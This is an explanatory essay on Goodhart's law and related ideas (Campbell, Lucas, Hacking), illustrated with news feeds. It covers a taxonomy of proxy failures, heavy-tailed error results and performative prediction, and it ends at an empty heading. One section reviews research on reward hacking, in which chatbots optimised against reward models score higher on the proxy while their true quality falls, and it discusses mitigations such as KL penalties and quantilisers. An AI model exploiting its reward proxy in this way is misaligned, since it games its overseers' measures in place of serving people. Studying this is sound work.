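# Goodhart's law when people respond to being modelled

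## Goodhart's law and why people are a special case

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it to control an outcome. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who proposed it in 1975 while working on monetary policy. People now apply it to exam results, hospital waiting times, company bonuses and social media.

A news feed that learns from clicks illustrates Goodhart's law. The company that runs the feed wants readers to find things worth reading. It cannot measure that directly, so it records clicks, and a program estimates how likely each reader is to click on each article. The program puts the likeliest articles at the top, logs what readers click and updates its estimates. The **goal** is what the designer or the people served actually want, in this case worthwhile reading. The click is a **proxy**, a measurable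 quantity that stands in for the goal, and **optimisation** is the repeated adjustment of the ranking to get more clicks. The proxy may be decent at the start, since people do tend to click on articles they end up valuing. After a year of optimisation, headlines that promise more than the article delivers may fill the top of the page. Clicks would then be a less reliable sign that an article is worth reading, and this weakening of the link between proxy and goal is called a **Goodhart effect**.

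### Four statements of the problem

In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He had in mind the regularities that linked the stock of money to national income and so to inflation. In the early 1970s several central banks chose whichever measure of money had tracked income most steadily, hoping to control income by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had failed. In a reference entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the oil shock and high inflation would have weakened some of them anyway, but he was struck that the failures looked worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets.

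Britain's case shows how such a failure can happen. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced direct limits on bank lending with market mechanisms such as interest rates, a reform that Goodhart revisited in *Competition and credit control* (2015). Until then a cartel had fixed the rates banks paid depositors and charged borrowers. The gap between the two had never moved, so no one could learn from past data what would happen if it did. Once the cartel ended, banks competed for market share by raising deposit rates and holding loan rates down. The gap narrowed and at times turned negative, when companies could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Over six months of 1973 the broad measure of money known as M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent. Goodhart judged much of that growth artificial, with little meaning for the real economy.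 The narrower measure, M1, stayed close to what the old equations predicted.

In this case, firms and banks responded sensibly to new prices, and nobody falsified a figure. Goodhart called his sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Selection explains part of the international pattern. When someone picks the measure with the best past record out of several, it will usually do worse afterwards, even if nobody puts pressure on it, because some of that record was luck.

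The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate government programmes, had described the same statistical trap six years earlier. Governments tend to launch reforms after an exceptionally bad year, and the next year is usually better anyway. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) also worried that officials would change how they kept records once the public used those records as indicators, and that governments would come to treat the indicators as "the goal of social action" in place of the problems behind them. Campbell's law, as stated in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), is that the more an indicator is used in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

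Campbell's police example shows the two harms separately. Some American police departments judged themselves by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the rate misleading. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed. This harmed the justice system as well as the statistics. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

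In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas made a more theoretical argument. The large economic models of the day had roughly this form: next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance), where θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed the policy term and held F and θ fixed. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise the decision rules of households and firms, and that those rules depend on what people expect. If policy changes, expectations change, and θ changes with them.

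Lucas's first example was household spending. Suppose households spend nine tenths of what they expect to earn in the long run. A statistician who compares spending with current income will find a smaller fraction, equal to nine tenths multiplied by the share of the variation in income that lasts. If three quarters of the variation lasts, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If a new policy then makes income swings more temporary, so that only half of the variation lasts, the estimate drops to 0.45. It drops because people have learned that a pay rise is less likely to last, even though their tastes haven't changed and nobody has tried to fool the statistician. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but he denied that this showed they could compare policies. Similarly, a program that ranks a feed may predict tomorrow's clicks accurately and still be a poor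 guide to what readers would do after six months of a different ranking.

The wording most people know came later than all of these. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), adapted a phrase Keith Hoskin had used the year before and restated the idea as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects one, the less it distinguishes between students. This can happen even if every student has earned the grade.

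The four statements overlap but are not equivalent. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities and gives no cause for its collapse. Campbell gave a cause, pressure from people with something at stake, and added that the activity being measured suffers along with the number. Lucas's argument requires only that people revise their plans when the rules change, with no need for a target or a corrupted statistic. Strathern wrote about measures in general and left out the second quantity. Goodhart thought that his law contained the core of Lucas's argument but went further, because authorities that have set a target may also adjust their own conduct to claim success.

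Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, concludes that Campbell had the idea first and that Goodhart reached it later and independently. The 1969 passage supports this. Lucas claimed no priority and credited Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight with most of what he had to say. The law is named after Goodhart, and the specific claim about statistical regularities used for control is his.

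### Is the popular version too broad?

Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, complains that Strathern's sentence turned a technical point into a general case against targets, which Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, could hardly have meant to make. A thermostat both measures and targets room temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working. Central banks now mostly target inflation itself and have avoided the particular problem Goodhart described. Davies concludes that a target should be the thing we care about rather than something we believe is related to it.

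He is right about the history, and the advice is sound where people can follow it, but it has two limits. First, aiming at the right quantity does not stop people from misreporting it. A clinic whose funding depended on low smallpox counts would have a reason to miss cases, and Davies accepts that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart named. Second, and more important for feeds, nothing measures whether an evening's scrolling was worth a person's time as directly as a thermometer measures temperature. The company has to use some proxy, and how badly that proxy will fail is still an open question.

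### Why people differ from the wind

Some Goodhart effects involve no human reaction. An engineer who drills wherever a noisy instrument gives its highest reading will, on average, find less than the reading indicated, even though measuring the rock doesn't change it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish at least four mechanisms, only some of which require anyone to respond.

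People can respond to being modelled, whereas the wind blows the same whatever the forecast. A publisher can find out that clicks decide which articles appear, and a viewer can notice that lingering on one video brings more like it. Both care about the result, because it affects the publisher's income and what the viewer sees next. Measurement can also change people who know little about it and want nothing from it. Campbell listed this among the hazards of social research, since a test of attitudes or ability may be "a change agent" that informs or persuades the person who takes it. He suggested that publishing the number of road deaths for the first time might reduce them even if the police did nothing.

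**Adaptation** here means any change in people caused by measuring, predicting or ranking them. It doesn't always happen. Many readers never learn how a feed works, and many who do will not bother to act on it. How much people adapt has to be checked case by case.

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking named the general phenomenon in *The looping effects of human kinds* (1995). Experts classify people, who change as they or those around them react to the classification, and the experts then have to revise what they thought they knew. Multiple personality was one of Hacking's main examples. As the diagnosis spread, patients began to show more personalities, and more elaborate ones, than earlier patients had, and clinicians changed their description of the condition to fit. Hacking contrasted such categories with those of physics, because calling something a quark makes no difference to the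 quark. Looping can happen without a target or a reward, so it applies to more cases than Goodhart's law does.

### Three kinds of adaptation

**Gaming** means raising one's measured value without changing what the measure was meant to track. A publisher who changes the headline "Council approves new bus route" to "You won't believe what the council just did" may gain clicks, but the article stays the same. To detect gaming, a researcher needs a second measure of quality that the publisher has no reason to manipulate, and must check whether clicks rise while that measure stays flat.

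With **real change**, the underlying quality or conduct improves or worsens. A food writer who sees that readers prefer recipes that work may start testing every dish twice. A local paper that sees how few people open its court reports may stop sending anyone to court. Clicks go up for both the food writer and the headline writer, so click counts can't be used to distinguish them. Identifying real change requires evidence about the work itself, ideally compared with the work of similar publishers who faced no such ranking.

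**Preference shift** is a change, caused by the system, in what people want or how they judge outcomes. Suppose a reader opens the feed for local news, is regularly shown celebrity quarrels, and after some months looks for the quarrels and skips the news. The click record looks much as it would if the system had discovered an existing taste. Telling the two apart requires measuring what the person wanted beforehand and comparing them with similar people who saw a different feed. A reader's comment under Davies's essay cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen on a similar effect in schools, where grades not only invite cheating but can also lead teachers and students to care about the grade instead of the learning.

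A single event can involve more than one of these. The publisher's new headlines are a form of gaming, and over time they may also change what readers expect from news.

### What people do, what they say, and what is good for them

Whether a feed has failed its readers can be judged by three standards. **Revealed preference** is what people's behaviour suggests they want. **Stated preference** is what they say they want when asked. **Wellbeing** is how well their lives are going, which philosophers variously explain in terms of pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as health and friendship that count whether or not a person desires them.

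What people choose, what they say they want, and what makes them better off can differ. Someone who watches short videos until one in the morning has revealed a preference for the next video, but says at breakfast that they would like to watch less. Whether watching less would make them better off depends on what they would do instead.

None of the three is safe to treat as the truth. Behaviour reflects habit, curiosity and whatever happened to be on the screen, as well as what people want. Answers to questions reflect how people would like to see themselves, and Campbell warned in 1976 that once surveys are used to decide anything important, local organisations will campaign to steer the answers, much as parties campaign for votes. Researchers mostly measure wellbeing by questionnaire too, so their figures are also proxies. Preference shift makes matters worse, because a system that changes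 what people want also changes the standard they would judge it by. For example, the reader who has come to love celebrity quarrels may report complete satisfaction.

### The chain of claims

The common worry about feeds and similar systems joins together four claims:

1. Optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal.
2. People adapt to being measured, predicted or ranked.
3. Systems come to exploit that adaptation, scoring higher on the proxy by changing people instead of serving them better.
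4. People end up worse off as a result.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Clicks can stop tracking quality because the program has found the articles on which its estimates were too high, even if no reader or publisher has changed. People can adapt in ways that help them, as the food writer's readers did, or in ways too small to matter. The third claim requires that changing people raises the score and that the optimisation finds a way to change them. The fourth needs evidence from outside the proxy, because clicks can rise whether the feed serves people well or has learned to hook them.

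## Four ways a proxy fails, with numbers

The first claim in that chain, that optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal, covers several mechanisms that need different remedies. Scott Garrabrant sorted them into four types in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each type a simple model. In these models, G is the goal, M is the proxy, and the regulator is whoever uses M to select or act, such as a university, an employer or the company that runs a feed.

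### Regressional failure: selecting for luck

A university that admits the applicants with the highest test scores selects for ability, but also for luck on the day. The model is M = G + noise. Suppose that ability and luck are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The ability to expect from a given score is then:

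expected G = M × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(noise))

For a score of 3, the expected ability is 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5, so on average a high score is half ability and half luck. The correlation between score and ability is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71.

Suppose applicants now learn to inflate their scores. Some pay for coaching in test technique, some get last year's questions, and others do neither. Nobody's ability changes. The examiners shift the marks to keep the average at 0, but the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 4. A score of 3 now implies an expected ability of only 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.6, and the correlation between score and ability drops to 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45. The share of applicants who score 3 or more rises from under 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. A university that admits the top 1 per cent of scorers gets an average ability of about 1.2 instead of 1.9.

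The proxy gets worse because people inflate their scores by different amounts. If coaching had added exactly one point to every score, the ranking would be as good as before and the correlation would still be 0.71. Anyone who knew about the extra point could subtract it.

### Extremal failure: leaving the range where the proxy worked

A proxy may track the goal well over the range that someone has observed and badly outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions.

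The first way is model insufficiency, in which the regulator has learned a simplified relationship and the part left out is small until selection makes it large. Suppose a pupil who studies for h hours in a day learns h − 0.05h². Among pupils who study for between one and four hours, a straight line fits well and more study looks better. But learning peaks at ten hours, and a pupil who studies for sixteen learns only as much as one who studies for four.

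The second is a change of regime, in which the relationship between M and G changes at some point a, with G = M + x up to a and G = M + y above it. Viewing time is a fair sign of interest while the viewer is awake, but a feed that selects for the longest sessions will eventually include people who fell asleep with autoplay on.

### Causal failure: pulling the wrong lever

So far the regulator has only chosen among what was there. Causal failures happen when it intervenes, and they take three forms.

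- **Shared cause.** Some third factor X drives both M and G, and the regulator pushes X to its maximum. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. The teacher trains general test-taking skill, which used to account for part of the correlation. Once every pupil has the skill, only other factors link the two scores, so one test is a worse guide to the other.
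- **Intermediary.** The goal affects X, and X affects the proxy. Understanding leads to correct homework, which leads to a good grade. A school that hands out model answers fixes the homework, and the grade no longer depends on understanding.
- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets M directly, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.

These failures do not always harm the goal. The pupils with better test technique may be no worse off. But the proxy is now a less useful guide to what to do next.

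### Adversarial failure: other people's goals

In the last type, an agent with goals of its own breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases where the agent already had those goals from cases where the regulator created them by offering a reward.

A spammer is an example of misalignment without a reward. The spammer knows that a mail filter lets through whatever resembles a personal letter, so they write thousands of versions and send the ones that pass.

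In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law, the regulator's proxy is its goal plus some other feature, M = G + X. The agent knows this and selects for its own goal multiplied by X. For a feed, X might be how teasing a headline is. A publisher who wants advertising income offers the feed articles that are both profitable and teasing. Income and clicks may have been unrelated across all the articles the publisher could have run, but among those it does run, even light selection on clicks will tend to pick the profitable ones.

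In a cobra effect, the regulator makes its proxy part of the agent's goal, usually by paying for it. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, about colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras without considering that people might breed cobras to collect the money. Agents can also improve the proxy by selecting favorable cases. For example, a tutor whose fee depends on exam results can take only pupils who would have passed anyway.

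### Which types need people?

Only the adversarial type requires someone who responds. The other three can happen with inert matter, though people can make each of them worse.

| Type | With inert matter | With people who respond |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A noisy instrument reads highest partly by luck | Uneven inflation adds to the noise |
| Extremal | A wind gauge under-reads in winds beyond its design limit | People push their scores into a range nobody has studied |
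| Causal | A dense group of windmills slows the wind they were meant to catch | Pupils acquire the skill that used to link two tests |
| Adversarial | Does not occur | Spammers, publishers and tutors select with the proxy in mind |

The windmill case, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's, shows that even the wind can change once someone acts on a forecast.

### Disputes over the categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about Garrabrant's original version of this scheme, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" is not what Goodhart's law is about.

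On the first point, Manheim replied in the comments that the later paper had admitted the adversarial type was less clear than the others. Manheim also drew on further work to argue that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes who caused the failure, while the other three labels describe how it happened. The spammer and the coached applicant each belong under two headings, which makes the classification untidy. The adversarial label still matters in practice because a spammer will adjust to a better filter, while a noisy instrument won't.

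The second objection is stronger. The critic points out that taller people are better at basketball on average, and that height doesn't become a worse measure at the upper end merely because it was always imperfect. The critic is right when the noise is fixed. While the noise variance in the example stays at 1, a score of 3 implies an ability of 1.5 however hard the university selects. The correlation does shrink within the selected group, to about 0.3 among the top 1 per cent, but that is because their scores are so similar, and the critic sets this effect aside. With inflation, however, selection makes the noise grow, so the statistical relationship itself changes because someone used it. That is what Goodhart described, so the label "regressional" fits his original law better in this case than when the noise is fixed.

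### When more optimisation does harm

In the noise example, a higher score always implies a higher expected ability, even after the inflation, so the top scorer is still the best choice despite falling short of their score. Whether this holds elsewhere depends largely on how often very large errors occur. Adult height is light-tailed, meaning that values far from the average almost never occur. Wealth and video view counts are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few values are enormous.

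*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure M as the goal G plus an error independent of G, and works out what happens to G as a regulator keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction by M. With normal distributions, G keeps rising. If G can only lie between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, G rises and then levels off, so further selection is useless. The paper calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, G has the same limits but the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, and G rises and then falls.

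The fall happens because, under a power law, people who needed more luck to clear a bar also overshoot it by more. Suppose the average overshoot is a third of the luck required, and the bar is 10. Applicants with G = 0 need 10 points of luck, and those who clear the bar score 13.3 on average. Applicants with G = 1 need only 9 points, and those who clear it score 13 on average. So among applicants who clear the bar, the worse ones tend to score higher. With normal errors, the overshoot shrinks as the bar rises, and this reversal doesn't happen.

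El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the power-law case. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to a bounded goal with power-law errors. If the goal instead has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes a better guide at the highest scores.

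In the power-law case, "harm" means that G falls back to the average of an unselected group, so the gains from selection are lost. G can fall below that average only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the largest errors come with the worst outcomes and G falls without limit. Product ratings might work a little like this if the sellers of the worst goods have the most to gain from buying fake reviews.

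Dependence between goal and error can do damage even without heavy tails. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) showed that when both are normal, G keeps rising with M as long as the goal varies more than the error, whatever the relationship between them. After the coaching, the error has four times the variance of ability, so that guarantee no longer holds. If weaker applicants tend to inflate more, and the correlation between ability and error is −0.5, the score contains no information about ability. At −0.75, a score of 3 implies an ability of −0.75, well below average. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found a heavy-tailed case with dependence in which a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so heavier tails are not always more dangerous.

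All of these results take the distributions as given, and most describe the limit of extreme selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi say they did not consider malicious or adversarial players. A university can use the theorems to work out what follows from a certain pattern of inflation, but it would need formal models of gaming to predict how applicants will behave.

### Reward models: the case with a fixed judge

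Chatbot developers face the same problem in a form that researchers can measure. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments and optimised answers against those proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score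 therefore peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent normal noise could not produce this fall, so the simplest regressional failure cannot fully explain it.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in many settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends a closely related formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the effect as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

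Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could give an answer scoring 10,000 once in a thousand times and otherwise answer as before. Its average score would rise by about 10 without any real improvement. With heavy-tailed errors, even rarer and more extreme answers can keep the gain while shrinking the penalty towards zero.

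If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, by contrast, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, so they suspect that the fall in Gao's experiment came from dependence between error and quality. For example, if only middling answers have errors in their scores, nearly all the highest scores will go to those answers, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

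*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of whichever was smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers should therefore let the model move further from its starting point as they collect more data, but they should raise the limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the maximum achievable gain by about 40 per cent.

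The judge stays fixed in both gold-model experiments, so repeated flattery or exposure to new answers doesn't change how it scores. This makes the experiments clean demonstrations of overoptimisation, but it also means they contain no evidence about adaptation.

### Weaker optimisation, and where it stops working

If a proxy is useful at first and harmful later, one remedy is to optimise less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for this formally in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment thoroughly but has only limited information about what its designer wants. Under their assumptions, an agent that fully maximises the resulting proxy does worse than one that knows nothing, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. But for any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount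 which, at some level of optimisation, lets the agent do better than the one that knows nothing. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

A weak push toward the proxy works because it only shifts the odds among the options the agent started with. For a very small push, the gain in the goal is proportional to the covariance between proxy and goal among those options, so any positive covariance helps. A strong push makes the agent seek out rare options where the relationship may not hold.

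The two halves of the argument rest on different assumptions. The pessimistic half assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, though an extension allows groups of outcomes that share a value. It also assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to which results are achievable. The optimistic half requires a finite number of options, some of which must be better than others that look equally good at the start. It shows that a suitable proxy and strength exist, but it doesn't show how to find them or that every poor proxy will work. In both halves, the designer fixes the objective before the agent starts to learn about its environment.

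There are several ways to limit how far a proxy is optimised. Early stopping ends training before the proxy reaches its maximum, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect in their setup. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks a pool of ordinary options by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the pool. If one ordinary article in 10,000 is harmful, a feed that always picks the top article could choose a harmful one every time, while a feed that picks at random from the top 1 per cent will choose one at most one time in 100.

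Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require knowing how the error is distributed and hence knowing the goal. They recommend stopping early enough to leave a margin. They also judge the harmful regime to be a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but they don't prove this, and the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured are some evidence against it. A developer who can collect fresh human judgements can also keep checking whether people still prefer the newer outputs, and stop when they don't.

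All of this becomes less secure once people change their behaviour in response to the model. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that a model can change its own environment, but leave the problem out of their argument. A quantiliser's guarantee depends on the pool it chooses from. If publishers respond to the feed until one article in 100 is harmful, the same calculation no longer rules out a harmful choice every time. Gentler selection does not necessarily discourage gaming either. A university that admits the top tenth instead of the top hundredth may give more applicants a reason to hire a coach, because more of them have a realistic chance.

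El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a small case of this kind. A program recommends content to a user whose preference is a blend of a fixed taste and everything the user has already seen. The designer picks a setting by testing the program on a simulated user who is much less easily swayed than the real one. Across 100,000 settings, test score and real score had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best test score reached 61,099 in the test and only 986 with the real user, for whom another setting would have scored 56,539. The test failed because it understated how much the program would change the user's preference. The scoring formula exaggerates the gap because it gives huge rewards for near-exact matches, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling.

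## Theory: predictions that change the people predicted

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, the recommender failed because its designer underestimated how much it would change the user. Economists had worried about this kind of mistake since the 1920s, asking whether a forecast can be right once people have heard it.

### Can a public forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because people would act on a forecast they trusted and their actions would make it wrong. He compared this to Sherlock Holmes's attempt to escape Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes plans to travel to Dover, but Moriarty will expect that and follow him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty should expect that too, so the reasoning never ends.

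A forecast can defeat itself or help make itself true by changing what people do. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If an app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

A self-fulfilling forecast can do great harm and still look accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction appears correct in the hospital's records.

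In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a mathematical reply to Morgenstern. Let f be the published forecast and R(f) the outcome after people react to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. The outcome can't be below the forecast when f is 0 or above it when f is 1, so if R has no sudden jumps, the two must be equal for some f from 0 to 1.

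Simon applied this to elections. Suppose some voters abandon whichever candidate looks likely to win, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 66 per cent minus a tenth of the published forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 66 per cent, the candidate will get only about 59 per cent, but a published forecast of 60 per cent will be correct.

This argument shows that a correct forecast exists but gives no general method for finding it, and it depends on R having no jumps. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, a 2023 paper on self-reference in economics, cites the objection that real social reactions are rarely so smooth. For example, if school counsellors give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the pupil.

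Perdomo (2025) showed in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who randomises doesn't need outcomes to respond smoothly to forecasts. Suppose that an event becomes one percentage point more likely than announced if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point less likely than announced if the forecast is higher. Any single forecast will then be wrong, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50 per cent and a number just above it will be right on average, because the two errors cancel. Perdomo proved that a program can always find forecasts like this from data, often about as efficiently as if nobody reacted. The proof assumes that outcomes lie in a limited range and that the forecast doesn't change the other facts recorded about people.

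The forecaster is "right" only in a limited sense. Each of the two announcements is still off by a point, and the forecaster passes only those tests that treat two nearly identical announcements alike. Morgenstern was still too pessimistic, because forecasts can match the outcomes they cause. This doesn't settle whether those forecasts are the best ones to publish.

### Stable models and optimal models

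*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. A prediction is **performative** when deploying the model changes the data it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed population. A developer chooses the model's settings, written θ, to minimise the average loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying the model with settings θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the population it produces:

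PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

A model is **performatively stable** if it is the best fit to the population its own deployment produces, so retraining it on new data from that population would give the same model. A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk, taking into account how each alternative would change the population. These are the same model in a fixed population, but they can differ when people react to the model.

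Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ ÷ β. The three quantities are:

- **Sensitivity (ε):** the most that the population's data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- **Smoothness (β):** a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data change.
- **Strong convexity (γ):** the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. A sharply curved loss stops the best model from moving far when the data move a little.

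If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ, which is less than 1. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any assumption is dropped. In their simplest counterexample, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is above one half and 1 when it is below, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

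Retraining can also fail to find a stable model when one exists. Suppose the share of drivers who use a bridge is 0.9 minus the published forecast. A forecast of 0.45 would come true. But a forecaster who starts at 0.2 will see 0.7, publish 0.7, see 0.2, and keep alternating between the two.

### When the best forecast is false

Suppose a college publishes a forecast, θ, of the share of students who will skip Friday's lecture. Students are more willing to skip if they think others will, and in this example the true rate is 0.2 + 0.5θ. The loss for each student is the squared difference between the forecast and what the student does, coded as 1 for skipping and 0 for attending.

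If the college starts with a forecast of 0.2, 30 per cent of students skip. It retrains and publishes 0.3, and 35 per cent skip. The next forecasts are 0.35 and 0.375. Each retraining halves the distance to 0.4, where the forecast matches the rate. The convergence condition holds because ε (0.5) is less than γ ÷ β (1).

The loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate, plus the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true rate. The second part equals the true rate multiplied by one minus the true rate.

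| Published forecast | True rate | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.2 + 0.1θ, so the optimal forecast is 0. The college announces that nobody will skip, and 20 per cent of the students skip. The forecast is false, but it has the lowest loss because students are more uniform, and so easier to predict, when 20 per cent of them skip than when 40 per cent do.

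In this case the false forecast also improves attendance, but only by accident. If the same formula described the share of students who come to an optional revision class, the squared error would be the same, so the optimal forecast would still be 0, but attendance would fall from 40 to 20 per cent.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into learning, which means fitting the population as it is, and steering, which means moving the population somewhere more favourable. Suppose the college has settled on 0.4 and considers switching to 0. On the students as they are now, the loss would rise by 0.16, from 0.24 to 0.40. Once students react, it would drop to 0.20, so the 0.20 gain from steering would outweigh the worse fit.

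Ordinary retraining would not reveal that a forecast of 0 scores better than 0.4. At 0.4 the college's data match its forecast perfectly, so retraining gives it no reason to change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. To discover that 0 scores better, the college would have to publish other forecasts and measure the response, or build a good model of how students react. The third claim in the chain, that systems come to exploit adaptation, therefore holds only if the objective rewards steering, as it does here, and the optimisation searches in a way that can find it.

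*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, by Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), analyses a general family of yes-or-no cases that includes this one. They found that when people move toward the forecast, the optimal forecast is biased toward the nearer extreme, by an amount that depends on how strongly people respond. When the response is weak, a false forecast gains little. For example, if the rate were 0.3 + 0.25θ, the stable forecast would still be 0.4, but the optimal one would be 0.35. Issuing the optimal forecast would lead to a true rate of about 0.39 and reduce the loss only from 0.24 to about 0.239.

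When people move away from the forecast, the optimal forecast is biased toward 50 per cent. Tsoy and colleagues found that, in this case, a forecaster who ignores the reaction and publishes last period's rate ends up more biased and changes the population more than one who optimises performative risk. So accounting for people's reactions doesn't always mean manipulating them more.

Stable forecasts can be much worse than optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the two are close under certain smoothness conditions, but Perdomo's example with a jump at 50 per cent breaks those conditions. The randomised forecast in that example has a loss of about 0.25, the worst available. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of 0.01, because the event would then almost never or almost always happen.

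Economists often treat consistent bias as a sign that a forecaster is irrational or fears one kind of error more than another. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) offers another explanation, prompted by patterns in the inflation forecasts that staff prepare for the US Federal Reserve. If policymakers act on a forecast and the forecaster isn't sure how they will react, a biased forecast can have the lowest expected squared error.

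### Strategic classification

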